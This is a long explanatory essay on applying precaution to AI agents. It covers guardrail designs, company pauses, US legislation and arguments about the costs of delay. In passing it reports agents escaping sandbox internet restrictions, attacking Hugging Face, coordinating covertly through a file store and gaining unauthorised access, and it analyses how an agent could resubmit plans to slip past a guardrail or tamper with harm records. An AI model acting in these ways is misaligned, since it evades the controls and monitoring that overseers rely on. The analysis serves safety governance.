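S estimates the agent's capacity to act correctly, B is a deliberately high estimate of the risk not visible in a single action, and ε is a safety margin. B rises if the agent's habits change, if it treats groups of people differently, or if its actions form a suspicious sequence. For example, one transfer of $4,800 may be normal, but five in a row to the same account may be an attempt to stay below a reporting threshold. Marín and Chaudhary offer only theoretical arguments that RiskGate would catch known failures, and leave measurements for later. They also accept that their three sources of risk may not cover an agent that hides a misaligned goal.

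### Who defines harm?

A guardrail needs a definition of harm before it can estimate the probability of harm. The 2024 design treats each reading of an instruction as a separate model. For example, if it is unclear whether "do not damage customer records" forbids deleting duplicates, the guardrail acts on the strictest reading that is still plausible. This handles ambiguous instructions, but not harms that no reading of the instruction includes.

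Bengio and colleagues agree that harm is very difficult to define, but reply that the definition needn't be perfect because only the guardrail uses it and training doesn't optimise for it. Training therefore wouldn't directly reward an agent for exploiting gaps in the definition, but an agent behind the guardrail could still look for harmful actions that the definition misses.

An agent could also tamper with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, a model that predicts harm and a model that predicts *recorded* harm fit the evidence equally well. With a low enough α, the 2024 guardrail keeps both models. It can then reject an attempt to tamper with the records if the first model predicts harm from the tampering.

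### When the estimate is wrong

The guarantees for the first two designs assume that the true model is among those the system considers. Scientist AI's theorem measures danger by the best estimate the available data allow, so it doesn't cover dangers that the data don't reveal. In practice, a neural network would also have to approximate these calculations, and an agent might learn which harmful actions the network misjudges.

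Even rare mistakes by a guardrail matter if the agent can keep trying. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans, and an agent submits different versions of a harmful plan until one is accepted. If the mistakes are independent, the agent has a 63% chance of getting a version approved within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. Limiting resubmissions would help, as would alerting a person after several rejections.

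*AI Safety* (2026) suggests adding other controls that are at least partly independent of the predictor. If two independent checks each miss 1% of harmful plans, only one in 10,000 gets past both, but the second check may add almost nothing if both tend to miss the same plans. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, similarly criticises putting safety inside a model, because one flaw then affects every deployment. A separate guardrail partly addresses this problem, but if most companies bought the same one, its flaws would be just as widespread.

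### Many cautious decisions can add up

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. In the exploding game, even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities allowed many deaths when C was 10%, because the risks built up turn by turn. Risks also build up across agents. If 100 agents each take one action with a 0.9% chance of causing harm, every action passes a 1% limit, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful result is about 60%.

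Bengio and colleagues discuss dividing a total risk budget among a system's decisions over a fixed period. To keep the total risk for 100 agents at about 1%, each could take a risk of only 0.01%. The database merger would then exceed the limit even under the most optimistic of the three models, in which its chance of harm is 0.1%. A shared budget therefore makes it much harder for an agent to be both cautious and useful.

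Budgets also miss harms that no single action causes. When many agents cause a bank run, for example, each could correctly predict that its own withdrawal would be harmless. The safety theorem for Scientist AI covers only one predictor, and Scientist AI's designers leave groups of interacting predictors to future work. Someone who can see the whole group would still have to limit how many agents act at once.

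## Where have companies and governments acted on precaution, and what came of it?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, because it worried that people might use the model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on the key tests, and Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for the stricter standard and was applying it "as a precautionary measure".

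The safeguards included automatic filters that block a narrow class of answers about such weapons, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One control that Anthropic described limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. In an invented example, if the weights filled a terabyte and the limit were ten megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, which would give staff time to notice. Like a cap on an agent's payments, this control works without an estimate of how likely a theft is.

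### What "cannot rule out" changes

Anthropic's policy required the stricter standard for any model that reached a danger threshold. It reversed the burden of proof by also requiring that standard for any model that Anthropic had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 50 points on a test of weapons knowledge, and a new model scores 42 with a margin of error of 12 points either way. Its true level could be from 30 to 54. If the rule requires proof of danger, the model needs no extra safeguards, because nobody can show that it is above 50. If the rule instead requires the developer to show that the model is below 50, the safeguards apply. Testing with four times as many questions would halve the margin. If the score stayed at 42, the range would be 36 to 48, and the developer could remove the safeguards. The second rule therefore gives a developer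 who dislikes the safeguards a reason to test more.

The rule works poorly when the tests are too easy. If a model answers every question correctly, its score cannot show that it is below the threshold, and the safeguards stay until somebody writes a harder test. Models have already reached the ceiling of some of Anthropic's best tests of research ability. "Cannot rule out" may then apply to every new model, and safeguards introduced because of doubt would become standard.

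Anthropic's decision falls between the weak and strong forms of the precautionary principle. The company released the model and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. But Anthropic also set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, points out that in 2023 the company had promised to define the next level of safeguards by the time it reached this one. Its May 2025 policy did not publicly define that level, so outsiders can't check Anthropic's claim to have ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needed it.

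### Caution before release

The safeguards for Claude Opus 4 dealt with people who might misuse or steal the model. They would have done little about agents that attack someone during a test, before any customer has access. Companies have since paid more attention to that stage in their rules.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

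In December 2025 OpenAI said it would plan as though new models could pose a high risk, so it no longer had to wait for a test result before preparing. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 was a response to Californian and European law. It covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, models used internally that might get around human oversight.

OpenAI went further after the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. (Frontier models are the most capable of their time, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.) This applies the strong form of precaution to training itself. But the post calls full safety cases an "aspirational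 north star", partly because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

### The pauses of 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities, using the same wording as Anthropic. It paused some work on the model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. Eleven days later it announced a wider pause, and by the end of November there had been three more such measures.

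| Measure | Trigger | Length | Scope | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might be "Critical" | Two weeks, but longer for the largest planned run | Reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release | Tighter research environments that have passed tests |
| OpenAI, September to October | An agent reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days, until 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | A confirmed repair and further attempts to break the system |
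| Anthropic, training delay | No incident, but a decision to require a higher standard | At least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining of the next model, while smaller research continues | Better security and alignment |
| Anthropic, release pause | Filters against misuse that Anthropic wants to improve | No fixed length | General release of new frontier models | Better filters |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the two triggers for the August pause. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, while the largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. OpenAI used the time to extend its monitoring, which it expects to need about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

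After OpenAI announced this pause, some online commenters asked what evidence outsiders would see that the work was complete. Others suspected that OpenAI was citing safety to cover for a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter was $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic. That gap doesn't show whether the suspicion was right, because a company that is behind loses more by pausing but also has more reason to want an excuse.

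The September pause is easier to assess because it had a specific trigger. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), an agent was practising web searches on a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filters on the system that translates web addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then all similar work with its most capable models.

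This is close to the strict stop rule that would have halted OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation in June. OpenAI's written safety case for the training also helped. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, so when an agent got through, staff could see which assumption had failed. However, the gap came to light only a month after OpenAI announced its tighter controls, so passing one round of checks is weak evidence that no other gap remains.

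OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that it had barred internet access while training frontier models. The 11-day pause therefore led to a lasting restriction, which is more useful than the pause itself.

### OpenAI's rules of November

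On 18 November OpenAI set out standing rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The rules cover research, staff use and public release, and require a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Developers must also present a safety case. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for gaps. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the training job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

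OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that staff can use for other alarms. It connects every research job that runs a model, and it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. If the system breaks down, the models' output stops too. That default is precautionary because losing control over a job is a reason to halt it, whatever the agents are doing.

The 35 seconds are only a small part of the time an agent has before it is stopped. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false before the process stops. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, an agent could continue for about an hour after the first detection. On the evening of 8 July, OpenAI's agents were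 posting about 400 messages an hour to one another, so an hour is long enough for a discovery to spread.

A fast halt also wouldn't have helped in June, when staff decided not to stop the evaluation. The automatic stop matters more because it takes that decision away from people who might be busy or optimistic. But it works only for boundaries that a machine can recognise. A machine can detect an agent reaching the internet, but it may not be able to detect one using an ordinary file store as a message board until someone has seen that happen.

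### What Anthropic's delay buys

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's measures on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would postpone pretraining beyond January if necessary. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data, before later training shapes how it behaves.

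Because no incident prompted the delay, it is a purer case of precaution than OpenAI's pauses, but it is also harder to say when the delay should end. Anyone with access to OpenAI's systems could check whether the September gap was closed, whereas an outsider has no way to test for "better security".

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Its model suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

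Anthropic's stated purpose was to gain time for work on security and alignment, not to postpone dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to projects that include alignment. If 100 people work on safety for six weeks, they do 600 weeks of work, which would take one person more than 11 years. In the forecast, the date on which dangerous models arrive hardly changes, so most of the benefit has to come from this work. The forecast doesn't measure what the work achieves.

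A smaller commitment may delay that date more. Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept to this wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

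Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and would rather stop than slow down. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so six waits would add up to 84 days. But the real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while they wait.

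Gould and Bostock (2026) include this effect in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei proposes as the legal minimum would delay it by 126 days. These results broadly agree with Lifland's, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement is not independent evidence that the model is right.

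### What the US government has done

In June 2026 the US government took two steps that are hard to reconcile. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, calls this the first time a government restrained leading AI companies. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

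As written, the order is weak precaution, because it doesn't require developers to prove anything. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, which is much closer to strong precaution. Under strong precaution, however, a developer knows what it has to show. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether the government treats similar models alike or what evidence would persuade it to lift a restriction.

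Congress has several proposals for a more open system. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of them as they stood on 4 December: the FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligent AI.

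| Measure | What it would add | Form of precaution | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Voluntary access before release | Weak on paper, stronger in practice | Issued, with details of the framework withheld as of November |
| FRONTIER Act | A power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Nearer to weak | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Strong | Not law |
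| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators inside companies, liability, possible limits on capability growth | Between the two | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligent AI and listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced development | Beyond strong | Introduced in September, not law |
| Microsoft's proposal | Mandatory government tests and graduated limits | Between the two | A company's recommendation |

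Whether a regulator can only block releases or developers must get its approval first matters most when tests are inconclusive. A regulator that can block only models it finds dangerous must then allow the release, while one whose approval is required can withhold it.

The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This power is precautionary because the government could use it before any particular model had done harm. The Act's liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties applies only after harm has occurred. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If that is even roughly right, most of these measures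 would start too late for the first such danger.

An outright ban goes further than strong precaution, because a developer cannot get permission by providing evidence of safety. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) criticises the bill's reach, which is hard to limit because of the bill's list of precursor traits. A narrow list might miss a dangerous system, while a broad one could cover systems already in use. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress.

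In December, Microsoft, which builds its own models and rents computing power to other AI companies, proposed a middle course in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026). It calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for limits on autonomous AI research that tighten as autonomy, capability and risk increase. Lawmakers would give the authorities powers in advance to request information and extra safeguards first and, if necessary, to restrict computing power later.

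Setting up those powers early is a precaution, because a government that has to pass a law after the first warning may act too late. Whether mandatory testing is strong precaution depends on what happens when the result is inconclusive. Microsoft says in its summary that testing should inform decisions about what may proceed, which does not settle who bears the burden of proof.

### Does restraint by one developer achieve anything?

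If one company or country slows down, the others can carry on. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement saying that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing everyone down together.

An invented example shows when one developer's restraint is worthwhile. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe that year is about 9.6%.

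| What happens | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody changes anything | 9.6% |
| One developer stops, and the others carry on as before | 7.8% |
| One stops, and the other four hurry, raising each one's risk to 2.5% | 9.6% |
| Nobody stops, but all five adopt safeguards that halve their risk | 4.9% |

The risk the developer itself creates matters less here than its effect on the other four companies. Its stopping does no net good if they then rush slightly more. A safeguard that all of them copy does more good than one company's withdrawal.

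Amodei believes the influence is mostly good. In his account of a "race to the top", people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. His evidence is largely his own experience of recruiting.

The events of 2026 are consistent with his view but don't prove it. After his September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the call to slow down, according to Parekh, although Nvidia's chief executive had disagreed two days earlier. But OpenAI had already paused in August because of its own incident, so it is hard to tell how much companies copied one another and how much they responded to the same danger.

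A company's call for precaution may also be self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for profit produces bad outcomes but asks whether the industry should police itself, especially when the call comes from the company that is winning. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on news of the six-week delay in November. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that shareholders did not expect Anthropic to lose its position because of the delay.

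Shared standards would reduce both the pressure and the suspicion. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours collective action by the leading companies and government intervention. Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed common thresholds. A developer that reached one would have to show adequate safeguards before making its models more capable. If every developer faced the same threshold, none would lose ground by stopping there. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

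Companies would also need to know that their rivals were complying. Amodei's plan relies on embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with roughly the same access as employees. They could confirm that a paused training run had stopped. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But agreements between competitors to slow down can raise legal problems, so Amodei thinks some forms of coordination will need government support.

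The other reply to the argument from competition is that even a short delay helps if people use it well. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models then could not act coherently as agents, and researchers could learn little from them about how agents go wrong. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock reply that his proposals would not gain that much time, since 126 days is only about a third of a year.

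A year or two may also be longer than the American lead over China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. They could therefore take the full year or two and keep their lead only if China also slowed down or fell further behind. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He opposes a complete halt, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

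Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any country's lead allows. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That could help each side learn of dangers sooner, but it would not require either to slow down.

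## What does precaution cost, and does release teach more than delay?

Precaution delays or prevents any good the restricted agent would have done. Anthropic's six-week delay postpones any benefits of its next model, and a hospital that keeps an agent away from its patients' records loses any help the agent could have given. Critics of the precautionary principle think these losses are larger than its supporters admit. Many also think that people learn how a technology fails mainly by using it, so a long delay could leave everyone worse off without teaching them more about the risks.

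### The case for going ahead

*Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), lists ten such losses, from higher prices to weaker national security. ITIF, a US think tank, wants governments to follow an "innovation principle" instead. It argues that most innovations do good and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage them and add rules only where markets, courts and existing law can't cope with a harm that is more than minor. According to OECD's *The PP and innovation*, the European Risk Forum first proposed such a principle in 2013, in an open letter to the heads of the EU's institutions. The innovation principle has no legal basis in the EU, unlike the precautionary principle.

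Some of ITIF's examples concern safeguards that supporters of precaution often recommend. A 2013 law in Washington, D.C., requires a licensed driver in the front seat of every self-driving car, ready to take over. ITIF accepts that this requirement might suit the cars of the time. But the requirement excludes people whose disabilities prevent them from driving, and they may have the most to gain from such cars.

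Human review is another example. In a test that ITIF describes, 20 lawyers took an average of 92 minutes to look for risks in five confidentiality agreements and were 85% accurate. An AI system took 26 seconds and was 94% accurate. If a lawyer had to check every contract, nearly all the time saved would disappear. If a lawyer checked one contract in 20, review would take an average of about one minute per contract instead of 18, so most of the saving would remain. ITIF's objection is therefore much stronger against reviewing everything than against reviewing a few well-chosen cases.

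Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, argues for "permissionless innovation", under which people may try out new technologies by default. The law deals with most harms afterwards, through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection. Thierer's main reason is that firms improve their products by making and correcting mistakes, which they can't do if they are forbidden to experiment.

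Rules written in advance for emergent behaviour can cover only the harms somebody has thought of, so they may restrict agents because of dangers that never arise and still miss one that does. This objection is weaker against broad limits on what agents can access, because people can set those limits without guessing how an agent will misbehave.

Thierer also worries that rules stay in force after the reasons for them are gone, and cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found US agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations. That is a good reason to put review dates on precautionary measures, but it applies equally to other regulations.

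The philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle" starts from the freedom to innovate. Anyone who wants a restriction has to justify it and count the opportunities it would destroy as well as the damage it would prevent. This reverses the burden of proof in the strong form of precaution. For the helpdesk agent, whose tests were inconclusive, the strong form would keep a person in charge of access requests, while More's principle would let the agent grant them.

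All of these positions allow some precaution. ITIF accepts it for nuclear power, where a mistake can be catastrophic. Thierer reserves the strictest controls for harms with features such as high probability, irreversibility or catastrophic scale, and thinks autonomous weapons qualify. ITIF, by contrast, considers a ban on such weapons unwise. More wants restrictions to match the probability and size of the harm. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which AI agents are dangerous enough to justify precaution.

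The incidents of 2026 moved some agents closer to that category. In 2019, ITIF advised waiting and crafting targeted solutions for specific problems if they occurred. One has now occurred, so somebody who follows that advice could support rules on internet access during cybersecurity tests without accepting the precautionary principle. Thierer expected most failures of algorithms to be mundane and hard to foresee. The attack on Hugging Face was hard to foresee, and a single serious case doesn't refute a claim about most failures. But waiting for a problem is sensible only if people can recover from the first one, as Hugging Face did.

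### A benefit that delay could postpone

One of the clearest measurements of what people might lose through a delay comes from medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients step by step. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system decides what to ask about the patient's history, considers the physical examination, chooses tests, and updates its working diagnosis after each result. An agent works this way, although in the study the system could only request information about written cases.

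EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A cheaper version scored 81% on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems.

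If a hospital sees 1,000 emergency patients a month with problems like those in the study, a gap of 33 percentage points would mean 330 more correct diagnoses a month. Even if the gap were only a tenth as large in practice, there would be 33 more a month, and a six-month delay would lose about 200 correct diagnoses. Anyone who proposes the delay should have to explain what it would achieve for those patients.

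However, the physicians in the study worked alone, without the specialists they could normally consult. The cases were simulations, and the researchers measured diagnoses rather than patient outcomes. A correct diagnosis sometimes makes no difference to treatment, and an agent's wrong diagnosis might do more harm than a doctor's if staff trusted it too much.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO next with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but has given no start date. Patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with independent ones by physicians. The trial is cautious, and it is also the only way to find out how large the benefit is. Critics of precaution want evidence of harm before anyone restricts an agent, but the benefits they fear losing can be as hard to establish as the harms. On current evidence, delaying MAI-DxO could mean hundreds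 fewer correct diagnoses per hospital or almost no difference.

### Japan's reactors

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated deaths resulting from a precaution. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors and burned more fossil fuel instead. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. The increases varied because some regions had relied more on nuclear power than others, and the economists used these differences to estimate how people responded. They found that when electricity cost more, people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather.

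The study estimated about 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014, slightly more than the roughly 1,230 deaths that earlier research linked to the evacuation around the plant. The cities hold about 28% of Japan's population, so if people elsewhere responded the same way, the national figure would be about 4,600.

Comparing these deaths with those from the accident is a little misleading, because the shutdown came too late to prevent that accident and could only prevent further ones. Suppose another accident would have killed 5,000 people. To prevent as many deaths as the 1,280 it caused, the shutdown would have had to remove a 26% chance of such an accident. To save 4,600 lives, it would have had to remove a 92% chance. Those are very high chances over four years, so the shutdown probably caused more deaths than it prevented in that time. The OECD similarly complains that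 debates about nuclear power in European energy policy often concentrate on an extreme accident and neglect the average risk of each alternative.

When a government restricts a technology, people turn to alternatives that have dangers of their own, and this applies to AI agents too. These dangers can be hard to see. If high electricity prices contribute to a death, the death certificate won't show it, and a patient misdiagnosed by a tired doctor won't know that an agent might have got the diagnosis right.

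The size of the effect in Japan can't be applied to delaying a new AI agent. Japan withdrew a source of power that households already relied on, whereas a hospital that postpones a new agent keeps the doctors it has. The Japanese case is more relevant to agents already in wide use. A sudden withdrawal like the one the US Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic in June could do serious harm if hospitals or power companies depended on the models, which is a reason to restrict a doubtful agent early or keep a substitute ready. Engineers could also estimate the chance of a nuclear accident from decades of operating records, and nobody has comparable records for AI agents.

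### How often are alarms false?

Supporters of precaution usually reply with cases in which regulators ignored a warning and people died. Hansen and Tickner (2013) looked at the opposite mistake in *The Precautionary Principle and False Alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report. They collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and checked whether each had led to regulation that later proved unnecessary.

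Only four of the 88 cases qualified as false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and measures against saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In most of the others, the risk was real or scientists still disagreed about it. In some, no government had regulated, or the real issue was a trade-off between two risks. The harm from the four false alarms was mainly economic, although the swine flu response also led to some deaths.

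Four in 88 is less than 5%, but this isn't the share of all precautionary measures that prove unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner started from a list of complaints, so they would have missed any needless rule that drew no prominent complaint. A false alarm is also hard to prove once a government has banned something, because nobody can observe the banned thing being used without harm. And a case on which scientists still disagree might turn out to be a false alarm. The review does show that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable.

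It offers less guidance on AI agents, because developers replace an AI model within months, while a chemical stays the same through decades of study. The OECD cites a European Environment Agency warning that when any technology changes fast, its maker will have modified the product by the time clear evidence of harm exists, and can claim again that it is safe. The agency concludes that regulators should act on weaker evidence. But the same problem affects evidence of safety, since a good record for last year's model doesn't prove that an alarm about this year's is false.

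Most alarms about agents also concern far more varied harms than those of a sweetener. Anyone repeating Hansen and Tickner's exercise for AI would have to decide whether OpenAI's 11-day pause in the autumn was a false alarm. No outsider suffered harm, but OpenAI closed a real gap in its filters during the pause.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University in Britain, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI policy.

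A company's helpdesk agent can get into this position within a year. In the first month, the company could easily remove the agent's power to grant access, but it has no evidence that it should. A year later, it may have found a serious fault, but by then the engineers who used to handle the requests have left, other software sends its requests directly to the agent, and nobody remembers how the old system worked.

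People can respond to the dilemma by learning sooner or by keeping the ability to change course for longer. Collingridge combined the two, recommending small steps and flexible designs so that people learn quickly and each mistake does little harm. For the helpdesk agent, that could mean keeping two engineers practised in the agent's work and testing once a quarter whether the company can manage without it. The engineers' time is also a cost of precaution, but it enables the company to act on what it learns.

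Collingridge's advice doesn't settle how fast a technology should spread in the meantime. Economists have modelled that question, and two of the best-known models for AI give opposite answers.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a technology that makes many industries more productive but may turn out to be harmful. Society learns about the danger over time. An industry that has adopted the technology may find it hard to go back, so early adoption can lock in the harm. They conclude that adoption should be gradual, typically speeding up as people become more confident that the technology is safe. Unregulated firms adopt it inefficiently if they don't bear all the damage they cause.

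Surprisingly, they find that faster progress is a reason for slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. For example, suppose a technology earns 10 and has a 2% chance of causing damage of 1,000. The expected loss is 20, so using it loses 10 on average. If the technology becomes twice as productive and twice as damaging, it earns 20 against an expected loss of 40. Using it now loses 20 on average, so the case for waiting is stronger.

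Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, reaches a different conclusion by changing the assumption about how people learn. If regulators find out about harms only through real-world use, faster adoption generally reveals those harms sooner, so that regulators can react, while a pause doesn't reveal them. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the argument, gives the example of whether AI will replace workers, which is hard to judge before firms have tried to use it. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can reverse it, because otherwise they may learn about a harm too late to do anything about it.

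The two models therefore differ in whether they assume that knowledge comes with time or with use. How much this difference matters depends partly on whether people can undo the harm. An invented example shows both effects. An agent would earn 120 a year for three years, and has a 20% chance of a serious fault. If the damage is irreversible, the fault costs 1,000. If it is reversible, the owner notices the fault at once and withdraws the agent, earning nothing and losing 100. The table gives the expected value of releasing the agent now or a year later.

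| | Release now | Wait a year, if time reveals the fault | Wait a year, if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible damage | 160 | 192 | 40 |
| Reversible damage | 268 | 192 | 172 |

Waiting is best only when the damage is irreversible and time reveals the fault. The owner then gives up a year's earnings but avoids the disaster. If only use reveals the fault, the owner knows no more after a year and has lost 120. But if the damage is irreversible and the chance of a fault is above 36%, releasing the agent now would also lose money on average, and the owner should not release it at all.

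This disagreement has affected policy debates. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and executives asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Business & Finance reports that Acemoglu was among them and that no discernible pause followed. Amodei's later argument that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little relies on the same assumption as Gans's model.

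The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fully fit either model. OpenAI's staff learned about the message boards by running many agents, which supports Gans. But the agents were in internal training and tests, so learning from use didn't require a public release. Staff also had the main warning signs by late June, and further use in July increased the damage faster than it improved their understanding. OpenAI learned much of what it knows about the incident later, when researchers stopped to read old transcripts. Anthropic found its fourth case of unauthorised access the same way. So how much developers can learn from a delay depends on whether they have unread evidence and the staff to study it.

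### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

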